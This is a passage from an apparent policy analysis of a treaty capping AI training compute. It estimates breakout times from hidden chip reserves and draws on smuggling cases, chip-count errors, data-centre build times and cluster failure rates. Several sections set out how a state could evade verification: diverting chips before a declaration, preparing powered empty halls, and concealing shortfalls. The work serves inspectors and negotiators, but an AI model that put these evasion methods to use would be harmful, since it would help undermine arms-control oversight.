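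A ceiling might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. Developers switched from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. According to Epoch AI, the experiments found the Transformer 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, much of the progress depended on building larger clusters, and an agreement that stopped clusters from growing would remove one source of it. Small hidden clusters would also benefit less than large ones from the same inventions.

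The evidence for this is thin. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the preceding year although training compute had grown little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A chip ceiling would not stop developers from improving their data. The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, but a secret research group is harder to find than a data centre.

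The appropriate rate also depends on what the violator wants. The highest estimates are for catching up with existing models, which is easier because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, this method, called distillation, preserved 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the computation. A state trying to match a rival could use distillation if it had access to the rival's model. The lower estimates better suit a state trying to build something more dangerous than any existing model, because it would have no such model to copy.

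Most of these estimates use data that ends in 2025, and progress may have accelerated since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both larger training runs and better methods reduce loss, so the figure cannot be converted directly into a rate for F. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, loss will not keep falling this fast.

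### What a single training run leaves out

OpenAI published its record as part of a proposal to limit loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would avoid one weakness of F, because loss measures the quality of the resulting model regardless of how much computation went into it. But the limit would cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through trial and reward.

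The later stages matter a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open models whose pretraining was of equal quality and found that their capabilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over to the leading companies' closed models. But if a similar figure does apply to them, a violator could gain a lot without performing the large run that F describes.

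The MIRI draft accounts for this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By the formula, sixteen unmonitored chips would reach that limit in under seven months, and 10,000 in eight hours. A small reserve could break this limit sooner than any other above which the draft bans training outright.

Experiments, by contrast, lengthen the estimated breakout time. A developer tests ideas on smaller runs before the main one, and some large runs fail. If this work took as much computation as the final run, a state with 10,000 chips would need 781 days instead of 451 to reach 10^26 FLOP. A state that could run its experiments on declared chips within the rules would avoid most of this delay.

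F also leaves out what the chips can do after training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), enough to hold the weights of a top open model. At sixteen chips per copy, a reserve of 100,000 could run 6,250 copies at once. If the model could do useful AI research, those copies could start work on its successor. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model is useful without being built into a weapon, and seizing the chips afterwards would not recover copies of its weights, so other governments would have to discover the violation and act on it before training ended.

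Negotiators can still use breakout time to compare sets of limits. Halving the number of hidden chips doubles the training time whatever the value of F, and a longer assembly time delays every violator. Unlike the Iran deal, however, limits on chips cannot promise a fixed warning period for a decade or more. The September 2026 essay recommends aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure is likely to be at least one year, and tightening the limits whenever a new method leaks out. Even that margin may be too small. If the computation needed falls by a factor of six each year, a training time of three years shrinks to six months after one year and to one month after two.

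## How many chips could be missing from the count

Inspectors can estimate the number of hidden chips only indirectly. They estimate how many chips the world's factories have made, subtract those that parties have declared and those that no longer work, and treat the remainder as possibly hidden. That remainder is the most chips a violator could have without contradicting the records, so it is the upper limit on N in the breakout formula. Small percentage errors matter because the total is so large. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a miscount of half a per cent is 100,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

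### Counting from the factory to the data centre

Most public figures on the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from chip makers' revenue and average prices. For most estimates in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 per cent interval is about twice the bottom. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed total shipments of its main product lines. The figures for Amazon, which designs chips for its own data centres, are the least reliable.

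Epoch AI checks these estimates against the supply chain. AI chips are made from silicon wafers, usually by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The factory cuts each wafer into dozens of bare processors, called dies, and a packaging line joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates how many wafers, how much packaging and how much memory the estimated chip sales would have used, and compares the results with the supply of each.

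The supply figures are themselves estimates. TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 400,000 wafers at an assumed price of $20,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. For the first quarter of 2025, the two estimates differed by 13 per cent. Inspectors with access to TSMC's books would not have to guess the price, but would still need to know how many working chips came from each wafer.

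Researchers can then use sales records to estimate who owns the chips. Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI divides this half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American technology companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

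The last step is to find the buildings, but the public record of them is much thinner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the data centres Epoch AI had mapped, from satellite images, permits and company documents, held 15 per cent of the world's chips. Epoch AI has mapped only large sites, but its coverage has since grown. In late November 2026 its list had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At 700 to 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly the range from older to newer sites, these sites could hold 11 to 17 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock has also grown, probably to more than 40 million, so the mapped share may now be between a fifth and two-fifths.

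### Where errors enter

Some dies on every wafer are defective. The share that work is called the yield, and a small error in estimating it can hide many chips. Suppose inspectors know how many dies a factory has made and believe that 70 per cent of them work, when 75 per cent do. If they count 20 million good chips, there are actually about 21.4 million. Packaging adds losses, because a failed attempt can ruin both the die and its memory. Chips also break or go out of service later. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because it expects them to make little difference to the total, but a party could report working chips as scrap unless inspectors insisted on seeing the remains.

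The ownership figures also leave out all unsold stock. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, including $8.8 billion of finished products. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for sale to China.

After Nvidia books a sale, the chips often go to a server assembler and then wait for a data centre to be ready. Epoch AI estimates that this delay at CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out AI chips, fell from about three months in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply total shipments of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If five weeks were typical, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have been between the seller and a working data centre at any moment.

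Renting separates the owner of a chip from its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, hardly appear in it. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, a practice that the American rule of November 2026 is meant to stop. A register of owners would not show who was training what. An agreement would also have to specify whose ceiling a rented chip counts toward.

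Resale and shell companies cause errors that are harder to correct. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS found that the company's complex ownership may lead back to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites figures showing that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

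Customs records are another check on the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. China's share is nearly twice what the ownership figures show. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, because the ownership figures leave smuggled chips out of China's total. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share in those figures to about 9 per cent.

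### From 4.5 million untraced chips to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. They found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips could be traced to a particular company. They call these "chips", but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, since Google's 5 million H100-equivalents make up a quarter of Epoch AI's total. The number of physical chips would be lower, because many newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent.

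Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a violator cannot hide more chips than are missing.

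The reduction from 4.5 million to one million assumes that investigators could trace more than three-quarters of the chips that Epoch AI could not, a judgement the paper does not support with a calculation. The Chinese share may be especially hard to trace. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because so little is public. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors would most want to find those chips.

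The bound also depends on the total being right. A 5 per cent error in the total of 20.2 million would add or remove about a million chips, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual products are often less certain than that. The total also excludes unsold stock and chips from makers that Epoch AI does not track.

The count also assumes that a chip with a known owner is not hidden. This is reasonable for catching smugglers, but a government could order a company to hand over some of its chips, or a company could leave some out of its declaration. At the time of the paper, the mapped sites held about 3 million H100-equivalents, so more than 12 million had a known owner but no mapped address. An agreement could require owners to supply the addresses so that inspectors could visit and count the chips. Until they did, the figure of one million would cover only chips with no known owner.

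The bound is too high in another respect, because it is calculated as if one violator held every missing chip. Ordinary businesses that have never had a reason to report their chips probably hold most of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated that 98.5 per cent of chips could be tracked, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untracked.

Even so, an upper limit of one million missing chips rules out very little. Once assembled, a million H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days and 10^27 in 33 days, under the breakout formula's assumptions. The limit would reassure a party only if secretly gathering and powering that many chips were much harder than losing track of them.

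The same error rate would let the United States hide many more chips than China. If 72 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents are in the United States and 10 per cent are in China, declarations that are 99 per cent complete would leave out about 145,000 in the United States and about 20,000 in China. China would therefore have reason to demand a more accurate count from the United States than it offered in return.

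### Chips that escaped export controls

Smuggling is the one case in which researchers have tried to measure how many AI chips escaped a government's control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two routes, one in which shell companies bought small quantities from resellers and another in which cloud companies acting as fronts ordered larger quantities and passed some of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

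Epoch AI's April 2026 report covers two years instead of one. It estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The top of the interval is higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's bound on all missing chips.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the known cases of chips leaving legal channels, and separately estimated sales on the Chinese black market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 per cent of which come from two cases, Megaspeed and the American server maker Super Micro.

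The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. If investigators had found 80 per cent of all smuggled chips, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000. If they had found 10 per cent, the total would be 2.8 million. Neither figure is adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate for 2024 alone, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS median, but the two are not independent because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

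In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over the diversion of Super Micro servers worth $2.5 billion. They say at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reported that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026).

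In October, the FBI arrested a Californian businessman accused of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that the businessman sold American AI technology to the Chinese government.

Other evidence suggests that the prosecutions cover only part of the trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security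 Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has responded to such routes by requiring licences for shipments to five countries, with an exception for US-based buyers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

The delays matter as much as the quantities. About ten months passed between the Super Micro deliveries and the public charges. Officials knew something before the charges, because they had already stopped shipments to the front company, but many of the servers had gone by then. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A single violator holding all of them could have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months, including 120 days for assembly.

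### Hiding chips that a state already owns

The smuggling estimates show that a commercial supply chain can lose several per cent of its chips to smugglers even while a government is trying to stop them. They also show that an inspection can fail if inspectors see only what the suspect has prepared. But enforcement has been weak. CNAS put the annual budget of the bureau that polices American exports of chips and many other goods at $191 million. Fewer chips would probably go missing under an agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory.

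Evidence from smuggling is a much weaker guide to how many chips a state could hide from its own legal stock. Smugglers have to deceive a manufacturer, move goods across borders and find customers. Each step creates documents and witnesses, which led investigators to many of the known cases. A government that moved chips from a national laboratory to a military base would need no export papers or buyers, and it could imprison anyone who talked. The 25 per cent detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling should therefore not be applied to chips hidden under a treaty.

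In other ways the state's task is harder. The manufacturer would have a record of every chip it sold legally, so inspectors would know the chips existed and could ask to see them. The state would have to explain the missing chips with false accounts of breakage, resale or export, and keep those accounts consistent across thousands of serial numbers. Smuggled chips have no such records in the country where they end up, but they are scattered among many buyers, so a government that wanted one large cluster would have to collect them.

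Chips made in China are the least documented. Epoch AI estimates the output of Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, from analysts' reports and the press, and assigns all of it to Chinese companies collectively. Voronoi estimates that Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. No foreign seller has serial numbers for these chips, so inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factory records, supplemented by evidence of how much imported memory and equipment the factories had used.

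### The months before an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. The opening declaration would then determine the size of any hidden reserve for years. Parties would prepare it knowing that a count was coming, and nobody would have had the right to inspect them before then.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent twelve months account for 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If negotiations over the limits lasted a year, more than half of the stock to be counted would be sold during that time. Setting aside 2 per cent of the shipments from the last quarter of 2025 would have yielded 90,000 H100-equivalents.

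Diverting chips before the agreement exists would break no rule. It would also involve the chips whose records are least settled, since many would still be in warehouses, at server assemblers or waiting for electricity. A party could buy chips through companies with no obvious link to it and leave those chips out of its declaration. The violation would begin on the day the party signed, when it already had the reserve, so the time spent acquiring the chips would not count towards the warning time.

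Buyers have rushed to beat a deadline before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four and a half times as much as a year earlier. This was two months before the deadline for complying with the AI Diffusion Framework. Nobody outside the trade could tell how much was for Malaysian data centres and how much was for resale to China. Buying ahead of a deadline can be legal, and a surge before a treaty would be just as hard to interpret.

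Negotiators could reduce the problem by basing the count on records from before the talks began. Chip makers, packaging plants and memory suppliers could preserve their sales and production data from an agreed date, and inspectors could compare these with the opening declarations, much as Albright proposed for Iran's centrifuges. A party that began diverting chips before that date would still have an advantage. The method would work better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, because most of the relevant records on Nvidia's chips are outside the country that holds the chips.

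### What storage costs the hider

Epoch AI puts the price of a recent Nvidia GPU at $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so a reserve of 100,000 would cost at least $3 billion to $4 billion. Keeping the chips in storage would also forgo rental income. At the $2 an hour and 80 per cent occupancy that Epoch AI assumes for rented H100s, that would be about $1.4 billion a year before electricity and other running costs. These costs would strongly deter a company, which would have to explain the idle equipment to its auditors and investors. They would deter a large state less, since the Super Micro case alone involved servers worth $2.5 billion.

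The chips also become a smaller share of the world's stock as other buyers add newer ones. A reserve of 200,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 1 per cent of that stock at the end of 2025. The table shows how the share falls if the total stock grows 2.5-fold each year, in line with recent sales.

| Years in storage | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Reserve's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 1% |
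| 1 | 50 million | 0.4% |
| 2 | 125 million | 0.16% |
| 3 | 313 million | 0.06% |

After three years, the reserve would have lost about 94 per cent of its relative value, but only if production continued. A hidden reserve would keep its value for longer the better a strict ceiling worked.

A count of hidden chips also overstates their usefulness, because each chip needs a matching server board, power supply, cooling and fast network links to the others. Epoch AI estimates that a complete rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with its networking, costs up to $50,000 per GPU, so the supporting equipment can be a substantial part of the cost. Anyone who had diverted only the chips would have to buy the rest later, from a few suppliers whom inspectors might be watching. Storing complete servers would avoid this, but they take up far more space and are harder to move unnoticed.

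The hider would also have to keep some of the reserve as spares, because a large training run can stall when a few components fail, and a secret cluster could not return faulty parts to the manufacturer. N in the breakout formula should therefore be the number of chips the hider can keep running, which is smaller than the number missing from the count.

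## From stored chips to a working training cluster

A reserve of crated chips needs servers, electricity, cooling and a fast network before it can train a model. The breakout estimates so far have mostly allowed 120 days for this assembly. Construction records suggest it could take from less than a month to about two years, depending mainly on what the holder has already prepared.

The power and space a cluster needs depend on the type of chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) by themselves, and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Newer chips need less electricity for the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which tracks a data centre in Memphis, the site's first 110,000 GB200 chips provided about 278,000 H100-equivalents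 on 239 MW. At that ratio, a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 40,000 chips and need 86 MW. Nvidia fits 72 of these chips into a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, so the reserve would fill about 550 racks.

### Buildings, electricity and cooling

The building is rarely the main delay. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a disused Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Meta has installed chips in weatherproof tents, which use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). The first structures at one of Meta's tent projects went up eight weeks after land clearing began, according to *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) by SynMax, a company that monitors building sites by satellite.

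Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for work on the interior, the racks and the network. It allows longer if the power or cooling equipment has not arrived.

The electricity supply usually determines how soon a cluster can start running. The site needs a grid connection or its own generators, along with transformers to change the voltage and switchgear to isolate faults. *Mind the gap*, by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, gives average American waiting times in the second quarter of 2025 as 128 weeks for a power transformer, 143 weeks for a transformer that connects a generator to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear. A year later, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gave the same average for power transformers and three to five years for the largest. In several major markets,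 a new grid connection took more than four years. Gas turbines, the usual alternative to a grid connection, were also scarce, and one manufacturer, GE Vernova, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts.

These figures are waiting times for commercial buyers, and a state might not have to wait as long. Behr (2025) reported in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* that waiting times for transformers have doubled or tripled since 2019. Much of the delay therefore comes from other customers' orders. The Next Web adds that some buyers have probably ordered the same equipment from several suppliers. A government could put its own order first, or take transformers and generators from an existing plant. The United States would find this harder with the largest transformers, since imports were expected to supply 80 per cent of them in 2025.

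A state could also buy the equipment years before needing it. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes how American utilities stockpiled small pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023, which later shortened the wait for that type. Transformers have many ordinary uses, so ordering them early would reveal less than ordering AI servers early.

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio shows how long a finished building can wait for power. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, one group of tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, but the first four were not running until late August, when the gas plant beside them was operating at about 69 per cent of its capacity. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished by then but had no power. Epoch AI expected a power plant to supply six of them by the end of November 2026 and the other six to wait until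 mid-2028.

Cooling is quicker to install, but the building has to suit it. A rack of 72 GB200s uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid has to flow through metal plates attached to the chips. To use these racks in an existing government server room, a state would need to install pipes and pumps inside and large chillers outside, where satellites can see them.

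### Racks, cables and software

Once the site is ready, installation can be fast. At the first Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack reached the data center floor, according to Nvidia, which supplied the chips. Training may have begun on only part of the cluster, so 19 days is best read as the minimum for a company with complete racks, an experienced supplier and no need to hide the work.

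The network takes careful planning because its links only work over short distances. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks reach about three metres and the usual optical links about 50 metres. A published design for 8,192 GPUs has 256 switches connected to the servers and another 36 that connect those switches to one another. At the same ratio, 100,000 GPUs would need more than 3,000 switches connected to the servers, though larger switches would reduce the number.

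Software is the easiest part to prepare in advance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used ordinary processors to simulate a cluster of that size before the real one was available. The simulation skipped the arithmetic but ran the surrounding programs. Engineers found that the routine for deciding which parts of the cluster are healthy took nine seconds, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds. The real cluster later matched that figure. A violator could run the same kind of simulation without touching its hidden chips, and could test the training code on a small declared cluster.

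Some installation faults appear only when the machines run together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, says that testing on two clusters exposed badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order. The team depended on close help from the hardware vendors. People building a secret cluster with foreign equipment would have to do without that help or risk revealing the cluster's purpose to the vendor.

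Construction also takes many workers. Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas built for OpenAI, had about 3,000 on site in July 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need far fewer, since Abilene is about ten times as large, but it would still need electricians, pipefitters and network technicians.

Some of the technicians would have to stay to make common repairs, such as reseating the small devices that turn electrical signals into light and cleaning dust off optical fibres. Microsoft tested running servers without technicians between 2018 and 2020, using a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but they contained no GPUs and nobody could repair them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a large training run in such capsules would need either very difficult underwater maintenance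 or a lot of spare equipment.

### How quickly companies have built

The first Colossus is still the fastest-built cluster of about 100,000 chips. Nvidia reports that the building work and the computer together took 122 days, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company had been told to expect 24 months. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as built "from scratch", but xAI had a large building from the first day because it used an existing factory. Work on the racks took only the last 19 days before training, and the other hundred or so days went mostly to preparing the site.

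| Site | Starting point | Time | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (2024) | Disused factory | 122 days | 100,000 H100s |
| Colossus 1, expansion | Working data centre | 92 days | 200,000 GPUs |
| Colossus 2, first phase (2025) | Land beside an existing building | Under 8 months | 278,000 H100-equivalents |
| Colossus 2, to June 2026 | The same | 15.5 months | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
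| Clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI | New construction | About 15 months | Similar to the first phase of Colossus 2 |
| Stargate Abilene | New construction | About 2 years (planned) | 1.2 gigawatts |

Published build times for the same site can differ because they end at different milestones. Bisnow reported that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months. Epoch AI's satellite record shows that the site had enough chillers for 200 MW in early September 2025, a little over six months after land clearing began, but its gas turbines were not yet fully connected. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to 19 October, about six weeks later. xAI had put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

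In ordinary projects, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for reaching a full gigawatt, about ten times the power that a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need. SynMax studied 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and found that the median build time was five months shorter than in its earlier data.

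These records overrepresent projects that went well. SynMax notes that developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, but that only about 200 were likely to open that year. A planner who looks only at completed sites would miss those still waiting for a grid connection. Nearly all the detailed records are also American, so we can infer little from them about how fast China could build, especially if its government gave one project priority over every other customer for electrical equipment.

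Secrecy would probably slow construction. xAI could fly in suppliers, run generators in the open and pay for fast delivery, all of which would attract attention at a hidden site. But a state can overrule local planning and environmental rules, which delay companies by months. The 122-day record is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-prepared state with a suitable building, but optimistic for one starting from bare land.

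### Why a new cluster runs below its full speed

Large training runs proceed in short steps, about 20 seconds each on Meta's largest cluster. Normally every GPU has to finish its share of a step before the next step can begin. If a single GPU fails, the whole run stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

Failures often interrupt large training runs. Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3, about 40 per cent lower, for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. That run spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. Memory faults were the largest single cause of its interruptions, at 23 per cent.

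Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software, gives an example in which each link between a server and a switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 such links, the first failure would come in less than half an hour.

Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures of all types at 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster took up to ten minutes, which would leave as little as eight minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent, for training. This estimate may be too pessimistic for a mature cluster. If servers failed at the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes and spend 80 per cent of its time training.

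Meta reached the same 80 per cent by another method. It divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU failed, only its group had to restart while the others carried on. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. Meta has published the method, but a violator would still have to make it work on its own equipment.

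These interruptions would lengthen a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would otherwise take 33 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the cluster trains 80 per cent of the time, the run takes 41 days, and at 44 per cent it takes 75. A reserve of 40,000 newer chips would probably be interrupted less often than one of 100,000 H100s, because it would have fewer parts that could fail.

Some faults slow a cluster without stopping it. *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow servers, reports that removing them cut the average training step from 17 seconds to 10. Other faults corrupt the results. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

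New equipment is especially unreliable. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent as engineers dealt with recurring problems. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. The longest that any large job ran there without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours by July. Chips that had spent years in crates would go through this early period of frequent failures inside the hidden site.

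### Three states of readiness

A hidden reserve's breakout time therefore depends heavily on where the chips are when the state decides to use them. The next table gives a range for each case, assuming 100,000 H100-equivalents and a target of 10^26 FLOP. The last column adds 33 to 75 days of training.

| State of the reserve | Months until training starts | Evidence | Months until the run is complete |
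|---|---|---|---|
| In storage, with no site | 4 to 24 | Colossus 1 for the low end, with a vacant building and quick access to power; Colossus 2 and ordinary new builds for the rest | 5 to 27 |
| In storage, with a powered and cooled site ready | 1 to 5 | 19 days from first rack to training at Colossus 1; 92 days for its expansion; Epoch AI's 150 days for fitting out a building | 2 to 8 |
| Installed and already running | 0 to 1 | Meta's restarts of 100,000 GPUs in about ten minutes | 1 to 4 |

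The evidence is strongest for the first row, which is based on records that give dates for several sites, though a state that joined the normal queue for transformers could take longer than 24 months. The second row depends more on judgement, because companies seldom leave a powered building empty and then fill it all at once. In the third row, restarting the machines takes minutes, and the estimate allows up to a month to prepare the data and code for a new run.

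Preparing a site in advance could save well over a year, far more than doubling the number of chips would, and it might not break the agreement. If the agreement limited only chips, a party could build an empty hall with 100 MW of power and cooling and describe it as a commercial data centre that had lost its customer.

Data halls with power but no chips could be common when a ceiling took effect, because companies would have many half-built data centres and would not be allowed to fill them. Inspectors would then need to know about both chips and large buildings with spare power. Otherwise, they might assume that a stored reserve was a year or two from use when it was only a few months away.

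## Making new chips at home

A state with its own chip industry can keep making chips after the count instead of relying only on those it hid beforehand, so the N in the breakout formula rises every month. China is the main case because it already makes AI chips and American export controls have given it a strong reason to make more. Its experience also shows which steps are hardest for a state cut off from foreign suppliers.

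### A stock that grows every month

Suppose a state starts with no chips and installs r H100-equivalents a day, each of which begins training at once. After t days it has r × t chips. On average, half that number was running during the period, so the chips have worked a total of r × t² / 2 chip-days. If one chip performs c FLOP a day, the time needed to reach the target compute F is

t = √(2F / (r × c))

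At 35 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A state that installs 5,000 of them a month, or about 164 a day, reaches 10^26 FLOP about 200 days after the first installation, when it has about 33,000 chips. Doubling output to 10,000 a month shortens this to 142 days, and doubling output again shortens it to 100. Each doubling reduces the time by only 29 per cent, whereas doubling a fixed stock would halve the training time.

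The cluster does half its work in the last 59 of the 200 days, so a late start delays the finish only slightly. If the data centre is not ready until day 120, and the state then switches on all the chips it has saved, the run ends around day 234 instead of day 200. A modest hidden reserve makes more difference. If the state starts with 10,000 chips and adds the same monthly output, the run takes 149 days. With the reserve alone, it would take 331.

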